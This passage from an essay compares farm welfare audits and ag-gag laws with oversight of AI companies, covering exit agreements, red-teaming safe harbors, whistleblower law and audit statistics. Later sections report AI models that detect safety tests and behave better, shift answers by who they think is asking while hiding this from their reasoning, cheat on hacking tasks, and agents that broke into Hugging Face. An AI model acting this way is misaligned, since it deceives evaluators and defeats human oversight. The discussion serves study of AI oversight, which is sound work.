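Charnock and colleagues describe a legal risk that could discourage AI companies from hiring strict evaluators. A court could order a company to hand over what its evaluators found, as a federal court did when it made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. If thorough assessments remain voluntary, the companies that accept them take on legal and reputational risks that the others avoid. An egg producer that chooses a stricter welfare scheme faces a similar disadvantage, but it can at least charge more for its eggs.

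## How both industries have limited outside scrutiny

Farm auditors and embedded evaluators both come by invitation. Animal activists who want to see a farm uninvited often take a job there and wear a hidden camera. Since 1990, several American states have passed laws against this, which critics call "ag-gag" laws. AI companies have no such laws, but they have other ways to limit what staff and outside researchers can find out or tell the public.

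### What ag-gag laws forbid

Kansas passed the first of these laws in 1990, and Montana and North Dakota followed a year later, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *An overview of “ag-gag” laws*. Most of the others date from 2012 or later. ASPCA's *What Is Ag-Gag Legislation?* reports that bills have appeared in more than half of state legislatures, though most of them failed. The laws that passed take several forms:

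- Utah made it a crime to record farm operations without the owner's consent.
- Iowa made it a crime to lie in order to enter a farm or get a job there.
- Missouri requires people who work with farm animals to give any footage of suspected abuse to law enforcement within 24 hours.
- Arkansas and North Carolina let businesses sue people who make unauthorised recordings in areas closed to the public.
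- Texas and Kentucky restrict the use of drones to film large livestock farms.

Under Missouri's rule, an investigator who films a worker kicking a cow on Monday must hand over the footage by Tuesday, when it shows only one worker on one day. A manager could then blame that worker, and the investigator would have little chance to find out whether others did the same. The rule's supporters told KBIA (2014), a local radio station, that it lets the authorities deal with cruelty quickly. But Missouri Revised Statutes' *Recordings of farm animals alleged to be abused or neglected* (2023) imposes this duty only on people who make a recording, so a worker who sees the same kick and doesn't film it has no duty under this rule to tell anyone.

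### Trespass, fraud and disease

Farm groups say they are protecting property. In a brief to the US Supreme Court, the American Farm Bureau Federation (2023), the pork producers' trade body and others argued that the right to free speech does not include a right to gather information on private land. They called undercover work fraud, because the farm pays to hire and train someone who took the job to harm it. They also wrote that well over 95 percent of American farms are family homes, and that some activists have committed arson and vandalism and made threats.

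Disease is another reason for keeping outsiders off farms. In *A State-By-State Guide to “Ag-Gag” Legislation*, Glenn, JoLee and Zimmer (2025) warn that unwanted visitors could cause "irreparable bio-security harms" or even deliberately contaminate food. They are lawyers at Husch Blackwell, which advises the industry. They also complain that activists edit videos misleadingly, and that the resulting damage to a farm's reputation can force it to close.

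Preventing disease is a good reason to keep strangers out of barns, especially people who have just been on another farm. It is a weaker reason to punish filming, because a camera adds little risk of infection and a hired investigator follows the same hygiene routine as any other worker. The fraud argument is harder to dismiss, because investigators do lie to employers who have to trust their staff. But states already had laws against trespass, theft and arson, so much of the dispute is about whether filming deserves an extra penalty.

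Farm groups had reason to think that ordinary lawsuits wouldn't deter anyone. In 1992 the supermarket chain Food Lion sued the broadcaster ABC, whose reporters had secretly filmed how the chain handled meat. A jury awarded Food Lion $5.5 million, which the trial court cut to $315,000. In 1999 an appeals court agreed that the reporters had trespassed and been disloyal employees, but it reduced the damages to two dollars. Some people see the case as the foundation for the later farm laws, according to the ABA Journal.

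### What hidden cameras found

In late 2007 an investigator from the Humane Society of the United States worked for about six weeks at the Hallmark slaughterhouse in Chino, California, and filmed workers using forklifts, electric prods and high-pressure hoses to force sick cows to their feet. The plant had passed outside audits of its animal handling that year, and government inspectors worked there every day. The video led to the record meat recall of 2008 and to criminal convictions of workers, and the plant closed. In 2009 the US Department of Agriculture banned the slaughter of all adult cattle too weak or injured to stand.

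Auditors and inspectors missed this abuse partly because workers knew who they were, whereas the investigator's coworkers had no reason to behave differently. The investigator also had far more time. If workers at a plant mistreat animals on one day in ten, an investigator who works there for 30 days has a 96 percent chance of being present on at least one such day, compared with 10 percent for a single surprise audit.

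Investigators can't replace auditors, though. They visit few sites and rarely take measurements that can be compared between farms, so footage like Animal Rising's from farms in the RSPCA's scheme doesn't show how common abuse is.

Certified farms need undercover investigations too. PETA filmed the abuse at Plainville Farms, a certified turkey producer, in Pennsylvania, where an ag-gag bill had failed in 2013. In Iowa, an investigator who lied to get the same job could face prosecution. Ag-gag laws therefore make it harder to find out when a certificate is wrong, even though few of them mention certification.

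Another investigation in 2012, at an Idaho dairy farm, led to one of the best-known ag-gag laws. Mercy For Animals, an animal rights group, released footage of workers dragging a cow by a chain around her neck and repeatedly beating, kicking and jumping on cows. The owner fired the workers in the video, introduced new procedures and carried out a welfare audit. A court convicted one worker of animal cruelty. The owner's family received threats.

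The Idaho Dairymen's Association, a trade group, then drafted a bill that the state passed in February 2014. Its lawyer told legislators that farmers were vulnerable because they live and work in isolated places. But the bill was also meant to protect them from the "court of public opinion". One legislator doubted that the bill would have existed if nobody had published the video.

### Which parts of Idaho's law survived

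Under Idaho's law, anyone who lied to enter a farm or filmed its operations without permission could face a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, compared with up to six months and $1,000 for ordinary trespass. A federal appeals court ruled on the law in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (McKeown and Bea, 2018). McKeown wrote the main opinion, and Bea dissented in part.

The court struck down the ban on lying to enter. American law lets states punish lies that cause a definite harm or bring the liar some material gain, but a lie told only to enter a property may do neither. Idaho had also defined farming so broadly that the ban could apply to a restaurant with a herb garden. McKeown gave the example of a teenager who books a table there in his well-known mother's name to impress his friends. Under the ban, he could go to prison even if he paid for his lunch. Bea would have kept this part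 of the law because he thought an owner's right to keep people out was enough to justify it.

The court also struck down the recording ban, because whether someone had committed a crime depended on what they filmed. A visitor could film a vineyard's art collection but not its winemaking. The ban didn't cover photographs, and Idaho couldn't explain why a video would invade a farm's privacy when a photograph of the same thing would not.

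But the state could still punish people who lied to get a farm's records, or who lied to get a job there and intended to injure the business. Lying to get a job brings a material gain because the job is paid. In Idaho, a worker who got the job honestly and then sees abuse can therefore film it with less legal risk than an investigator who took the job to look for it. McKeown added that prosecutors must prove the intent to injure, and that not every undercover reporter has it.

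### How Iowa kept its laws

Iowa passed four laws of this kind between 2012 and 2021, adapting them as courts objected. Tovar Jensen explains in *Eighth Circuit Reverses District Court* that after a judge struck down the 2012 law, Iowa passed a narrower version that applied only to people who intended to cause harm. On the same day in January 2024, the regional appeals court upheld both the narrower version and the 2021 law, which increases the penalty for trespassers who use a camera.

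The 2021 law also applies outside farms. Iowa Citizens for Community Improvement, a campaign group whose members film themselves protesting in places such as bank lobbies, challenged it again and lost in April 2026. According to the ruling, *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, Inc. v. Kimberly Reynolds* (Grasz, 2026), an ordinary trespasser faces up to 30 days in jail and a fine of up to $855. A trespasser who films faces up to two years and $8,540 for a first offence, and up to five years for a second.

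Judge Steven Grasz reasoned that a recording makes a trespass worse because people can spread it widely and indefinitely. Unlike Idaho's ban, Iowa's applies no matter what the person films, so the court used a less demanding test: the state had to show that the law served an important interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. To prove that the law harmed them, the campaigners had said that their members no longer filmed while trespassing, which Grasz treated as evidence that the law worked.

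Courts elsewhere have been less favourable to such laws. The table draws mainly on Glenn and colleagues' guide and Tovar Jensen's account.

| Law | What it targeted | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 1990 | Entering a farm without consent to take pictures, with intent to damage the business | Struck down three parts (2021) |
| Iowa, 2012 | Lying to enter or to get a job | Upheld the ban on lying to enter and struck down the rest (2021) |
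| Utah, 2012 | Recording without consent, or taking a job in order to record | Struck down the law (2017) |
| Idaho, 2014 | Lying to enter, get records or get a job; recording | Upheld the parts on records and jobs and struck down the others (2018) |
| North Carolina, 2015 | Employees who record or take documents in non-public areas | Barred its use against newsgathering (2023) |
| Wyoming, 2015 | Crossing private land to collect data for regulators | Struck down the law (2018) |
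| Iowa, 2019 | Lying to enter or to get a job, with intent to harm | Upheld the law (2024) |
| Iowa, 2021 | Recording while trespassing | Upheld the law (2024 and 2026) |

The courts disagree most about laws that require an intent to harm. The court that upheld Iowa's 2019 law thought this requirement limited the law to people who do real damage. The court that struck down much of the Kansas law thought the requirement punished a point of view, since someone who lied to get into a farm in order to praise it would not be punished. Laws with this requirement could cover many animal investigators. The American Farm Bureau Federation quotes the Animal Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group, as telling a court that it wanted stories that would damage a facility's reputation and business.

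The Supreme Court refused to hear appeals over the Kansas law in 2022 and the North Carolina law in 2023, so what an investigator may do in 2026 still depends on the state. The ASPCA counts six states with ag-gag laws, but its list and Glenn and colleagues' guide together name 11 with at least part of such a law in force, counting Texas's drone ban and a law South Dakota passed in 2025.

These laws could have an effect even with few prosecutions. The Animal Legal Defense Fund said it had carried out no investigations in Kansas because of the law there, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Shuts Down Kansas' 30-Year-Old Ag Gag Law*. Kansas has the third-most cattle of any state, and its law was in force for about 30 years. Nobody knows what investigators would have found, so a shortage of scandals in Kansas during those years is poor evidence that its farms treated animals well.

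### OpenAI's exit agreements

People outside an AI company depend more on staff who are willing to talk, because they can't learn much by filming its offices. Until May 2024, OpenAI made talking very expensive for people who left.

That month, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 200 times Iowa's largest fine for a first offence of filming while trespassing.

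Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman may have signed them without reading the relevant lines, but the company had clearly built the threat into its legal structure. Six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

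OpenAI's threat may have silenced people even though the company never carried it out, much as the Kansas law kept investigators away. It also meant the public couldn't tell whether former staff said nothing because they had no concerns or because they had signed.

Other companies used milder versions. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said it was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

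In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that AI companies have real trade secrets, but asked them to end agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge when the internal process had failed.

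### Testing a model without permission

Outsiders can examine a public chatbot more easily than the inside of a barn, because anyone with an account can test it. But a researcher who checks whether the chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen has to ask the same questions as someone who wants to make one. OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to bypass its safeguards, and other companies have similar rules. A company can enforce these rules by closing the researcher's account, which ends the research.

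Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce stills from well-known films. His tests were about copyright, but a company could also ban someone for testing whether its model gives dangerous answers. Researchers who need their accounts for other work may avoid tests that could get them banned.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Because a criminal could claim to be doing research, the proposal would let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, and would let people appeal if a company closed their accounts.

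Software companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security holes. Extending these promises to AI safety is harder in one respect, because a successful test may produce the instructions that the safeguards are supposed to block. Rules on what researchers can publish would reduce this risk. The proposal leaves companies free to refuse, and it covers only models that the public can use.

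Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from a law against breaking digital locks so they could test AI models for bias and other faults. The government refused in October 2024, after the Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their platforms, including account bans, and not from the law. If that is right, changing the criminal law would help AI researchers much less than it would help farm investigators.

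Researchers who do find a flaw may have trouble reporting it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Nine allowed reporters to make the flaw public, but only three let them stay anonymous. Of the four channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports. Many of the researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

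Companies can have good reasons to ask people who report faults for their names, since engineers may need help reproducing the fault. But anyone who broke a company's terms to find a fault would have to identify themselves to the company, which could then ban them. Longpre and colleagues built a form that creates one report for several companies and databases and lets the reporter stay anonymous. The form would save researchers time, but a company could still close the account of anyone it identified.

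### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profit groups, most of which had criticised its plan to change its corporate structure. The subpoenas were part of its court case against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop the plan. Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws, had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about California's SB 53, which Encode supported.

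OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. That was a reasonable question about a group that had joined the dispute, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety law. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

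The demands left people free to criticise OpenAI. Calvin spoke about the subpoena in public, and California passed SB 53. But a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer and search its files, which would be trivial work for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the subpoena his group received had made it nearly impossible for them to buy insurance. These burdens could deter future critics even if a court would have rejected most of the demand.

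### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't explain what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

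The researchers gave a different account in their own posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they made public. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

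Much of what both sides say could be true, since the researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while trying to help an evaluator do its work. In that case, the dispute is about whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI would have fired someone for breaking it in a less embarrassing context. Outsiders can't judge either point without knowing what the three researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI may be unable to publish that information, but it could let an independent person review the file and report a conclusion.

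In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warning had led to the dismissal. The two disputes suggest that the company's staff and managers have disagreed for years about what researchers may show to outsiders, though they don't prove that it uses confidentiality rules to remove critics.

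ABC News reports that the three researchers feared the company's messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Six weeks after that letter, OpenAI announced its arrangements with METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. These arrangements depend partly on what staff are willing to tell the evaluators. An engineer who remembers why Korbak said he was fired may answer an evaluator's question and volunteer nothing else. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

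### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting concerns or use contracts to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

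Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must give clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

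SB 53's protections would have helped little with the conversations that Korbak described. The law probably covers safety researchers, but its list of protected disclosures doesn't include telling a journalist about a danger, or telling METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The list made more sense when evaluators rarely worked inside AI companies. Lawmakers could now add approved evaluators to it, which would protect staff who speak to them without letting staff publish trade secrets.

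SB 53's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors, as well as staff whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. An accountant who discovered that a company had cut its security budget would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Many dangerous decisions in AI are still legal, so this is a significant limit.

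The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, are broader in that they can also protect someone who goes public. The person must usually have first reported the problem to the authorities without getting a proper response, or have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. This resembles what the *Right to Warn* signers requested, except that it requires a breach of the law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers, including contractors, who report dangers as well as violations.

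### The same aim by different methods

Farms and AI companies have used some of the same methods to control what outsiders learn, but to very different degrees. No source in either industry makes the comparison in the table.

| Method | Farms | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Up to two years in prison in Iowa for a first offence of filming while trespassing | No criminal law aimed at AI safety testing; general computer crime laws may apply |
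| Contract | Confidentiality terms for staff and suppliers, which Glenn and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024; terms of use that forbid bypassing safeguards |
| Control of access | Advance notice of audits; private audit reports | Companies choose evaluators, limit what they see and can redact some findings |
| Dismissal | Workers who see abuse often fear losing their jobs, according to PETA | OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute |

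The AI companies' record is milder in several respects. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms will probably lose only their account, while an activist caught filming on an Iowa farm could be imprisoned for two years. OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements within a week of the first news report, but Iowa spent more than a decade rewriting and defending its laws against such filming. The three researchers OpenAI fired criticised it publicly within days, which would have been very costly for anyone who had signed the old exit agreement. AI companies have also invited outsiders to examine unreleased models and publish reports, while few farms allow similar inspections of their barns.

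Ag-gag laws are easier for the public to see than AI companies' limits on scrutiny. Legislators debate the laws, newspapers report the votes, anyone can read the penalties, and a governor can veto them, as Tennessee's did in 2013. OpenAI's exit agreement bound former employees for years before outsiders knew about it, because those who signed it promised not to reveal it. Account bans and refused requests for data are also hard to count, since companies don't have to announce them and the researchers affected may not want to.

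Courts can also do less about a company's restrictions than about a state's. Courts struck down part of Idaho's law because the US Constitution limits how governments can restrict speech, but those limits don't prevent a private company from writing a similar restriction into a contract or closing a customer's account. A farm investigator can ask a judge to strike down a recording ban for everyone in the state, while an AI researcher who loses access usually has to persuade the company to restore it.

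## Where the comparison between farms and AI companies fails

The two industries differ in several ways, some of which make the welfare record too pessimistic a guide to AI and others too optimistic. One difference is that a researcher who loses access to an AI model can still complain in public, while the animals that welfare schemes are meant to protect can't complain to anyone.

### Victims who can speak

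A hen can't sue a farm or tell an auditor what happened the day before, so someone else has to see the harm and care enough to act. The people who sued Diestel over its turkey labels said the company had misled them, so a win would have compensated them, not the turkeys.

Unlike farm animals, people and companies harmed by AI can report the harm themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face gave its own account and California sued. An AI company therefore has more reason than a farm to expect that someone will notice a broken promise, even without an auditor.

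This advantage is smaller for the disasters that safety frameworks are mainly about. Someone who caught an engineered disease might never learn that a chatbot had helped to make it, and a lawsuit would come too late for anyone who died. Also, once the damages from a disaster would bankrupt a company, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to avoid a larger one.

### How much a passed audit tells you

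Much of the suffering on farms happens every day, so an auditor who inspects a sample of animals will see it. The most serious AI risks are rare or have never led to a disaster, so a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety for an AI company.

Suppose a beef plant is equally likely to be good or bad. A good plant fails to stun 2 percent of cattle with the first shot, and a bad one 10 percent. The auditor watches 100 cattle and passes the plant if no more than five need a second shot. Now suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or risky. A safe model does something dangerous in one of every 10 million tasks, and a risky one in one of every 100,000. The evaluator gives the model 1,000 tasks and passes it if it does nothing dangerous. These numbers are invented, except for the beef plants' pass mark.

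| | Beef plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad plant or risky model passes one audit | 6% | 99% |
| Chance that it is good or safe after one pass | 94% | 50% |
| Chance that it is good or safe after ten passes | Almost 100% | 52% |

Ten passes give almost no evidence about the model, although a single pass is strong evidence about the plant. If customers gave the risky model 10 million tasks a day, it would do something dangerous about 100 times a day. But an evaluator would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once.

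The example overrates farm audits because it assumes that workers behave normally while the auditor watches. It also underrates AI evaluators by assuming that they pick tasks at random. They look for situations where a model is likely to go wrong, and they test whether it has a dangerous ability at all.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a different weakness in tests of ability. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, but a model that fails may do so only because the evaluator used the wrong method. In one hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, but the same problem can arise with any model.

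To rule out misuse, evaluators also have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators versions without safety training, which attackers wouldn't have. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model. Slaughterhouse auditors don't have to outwit anyone, because they look for the harm itself, such as a failed stunning shot.

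The two industries are more alike than the example suggests. Some AI faults are common enough to count. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some abuse on farms is as hard for an auditor to catch as the rare AI faults. AI evaluators could track common faults much as auditors tracked missed shots, but this would reduce the risk of a disaster only if common and rare faults had similar causes.

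### Models that notice the test

Farm workers may behave better during an audit, but a lame cow can't decide to walk normally. An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, recognises nine out of ten tests as tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will see it misbehave in 0.1 percent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests won't correct the error, because the model will recognise most of those too.

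The evaluator's identity may also affect how a model answers. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment in which it kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model thought was asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the effects as small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in their answers harder to detect.

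Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. This would be the nearest thing to a surprise visit to a farm. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both could be right, since a sample of real use measures how often known faults occur, but a disaster might begin with something no user has tried yet.

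The UK's AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that AI systems may become harder to audit and investigate. Its report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), was based partly on 25 expert interviews. The institute has since tracked how well people can catch models misbehaving. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties this ability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

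AI evaluators have one big advantage over farm auditors, which is that they can copy a model, run the same test thousands of times and change one detail at a time, as Transluce did. Nobody can rerun a day on a farm with a different visitor. But a good result in an AI test is weaker evidence about ordinary use than a good stunning score is about an ordinary day at a slaughterhouse.

### Thousands of farms and a dozen developers

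Close oversight is more practical for AI companies than for farms because there are far fewer companies to oversee. The Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major AI developers with published frameworks, while Global Animal Partnership alone certifies nearly 4,000 farms. Placing ten full-time evaluators at each developer would take 120 people, while placing ten at each farm would take nearly 40,000. AI companies may also need that many evaluators. One auditor can score a herd in a visit, but Chiodo thinks an AI audit team should include an expert for every role on the team that built the model.

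Having so few AI developers also makes it harder to learn which kinds of audit work. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors included 473 factories. Suppose researchers split the 12 AI developers at random into two groups of six and gave one group independently chosen auditors. If five developers in that group fixed a fault and only one in the other group did, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise about 8 percent of the time even if the choice of auditor made no difference.

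A welfare scheme can also do a lot of good without reaching every farm, because each farm keeps only a small share of the animals. With AI, one careless company could cause a disaster that affects everyone, however careful the other 11 are. Therefore, a high average standard is worth less in AI than in farming.

### Who could drop an AI company

McDonald's could put pressure on beef plants because it bought from most of the large ones and could replace any of them. Few AI customers are in that position. A bank could move its customer service to another developer's model, but its business matters little to a developer with customers all over the world. The bank also has less reason to act. Diners might blame McDonald's for cruelty at its suppliers, but people are less likely to blame a bank for how carefully its AI supplier tests new models.

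Large customers would have more influence if they all refused to buy from developers that hadn't passed an outside evaluation, but they would first have to agree on what counted as passing.

Insurers have power over firms that can't operate without insurance. AI companies can generally release models without it, and an insurer would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. The insurer might exclude the largest losses from the policy, and the premium would then give the company no reason to reduce the risks its safety framework addresses.

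Governments come closest to having McDonald's power, because they can sue and can set conditions on what they buy. A government could require outside evaluations in its AI contracts, much as the buyers of meat for American school lunches set handling standards. But schools could get beef from many plants, while a government that wants the most capable model for defence may have a choice of only two or three developers and be reluctant to drop any of them.

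### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Other industries have also tried to regulate themselves, with results ranging from no measurable improvement to apparent success. Farming therefore doesn't look like an unusually good or bad example.

American chemical companies began a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the industry's main trade body had to adopt it. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI companies do under their safety frameworks. One of the trade body's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The trade body could expel members but, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without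 Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the pollution reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. They measured routine emissions because accidents were too rare to judge a company by, and judging AI companies by their record has the same problem.

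The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could have credited the programme with a general trend.

Members of British farm schemes, by contrast, broke the law less often than other farmers. Inspections may explain part of the difference. A farm that joins an assurance scheme can expect to be audited, but a chemical company could join Responsible Care and benefit from its reputation without being inspected. In this respect, AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care than like the farm schemes.

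In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. If a company joined because of pressure on its New Jersey plant, that pressure wouldn't directly change pollution at its Louisiana plant, so any change there would more likely be due to the programme. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants did not cut pollution compared with similar plants owned by non-members, and some estimates suggest that they polluted more. Members may have had fewer accidents, though estimates vary widely.

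Responsible Care has required audits by outside certifiers since 2005, but they don't seem to have helped much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants and other facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Accidents are so rare that the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but emissions are much easier to track.

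These results suggest that not every outside audit improves self-regulation. The trade body's own overview, the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, describes the audits as confirming that companies have implemented the programme's requirements. A plant could therefore have all the right procedures and still release as much pollution as before. The auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. An audit of whether an AI company follows its own framework would be more like the chemical audits than the Gujarat ones.

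The share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements also fell, from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. This could mean that voluntary rules prepared the way for laws, as Bollard argues, or that the industry stopped raising its standards while the law caught up.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams of experienced staff, some from other companies' plants, inspect each plant. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", as Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

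INPO keeps its reports confidential, which would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators. But it has other ways to make members act. It can take a problem to a company's board, and its pressure can lead a plant to shut down, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. King and Lenox add that INPO had twice given its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

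The United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to Camacho, but that is weak evidence that INPO works. If the true risk had been one serious accident every 50 years, there would still have been a 39 percent chance of none in the 47 years since 1979. Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they happen often enough to measure. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found that its work reduced these shutdowns. An INPO executive says that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so plants have a financial reason to take INPO's advice.

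Nuclear companies also have an unusual reason to care about one another's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact", and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. AI companies have no such arrangement. A disaster at one might lead to strict laws for all, but a smaller failure could send its customers to its rivals. King and Lenox point out that regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, while AI companies compete fiercely.

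INPO had a strong regulator behind it too. In 1991 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found no evidence that the regulator was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. That may be changing, because the regulator now plans to reduce inspections, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the plan goes ahead, it will be a clearer example than any in farming of successful self-regulation leading a government to do less.

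New companies may not accept the arrangement either. Only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors. An AI version of INPO might likewise start with established developers and leave out newcomers, who have less of a reputation to protect.

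### Certified coffee and bananas

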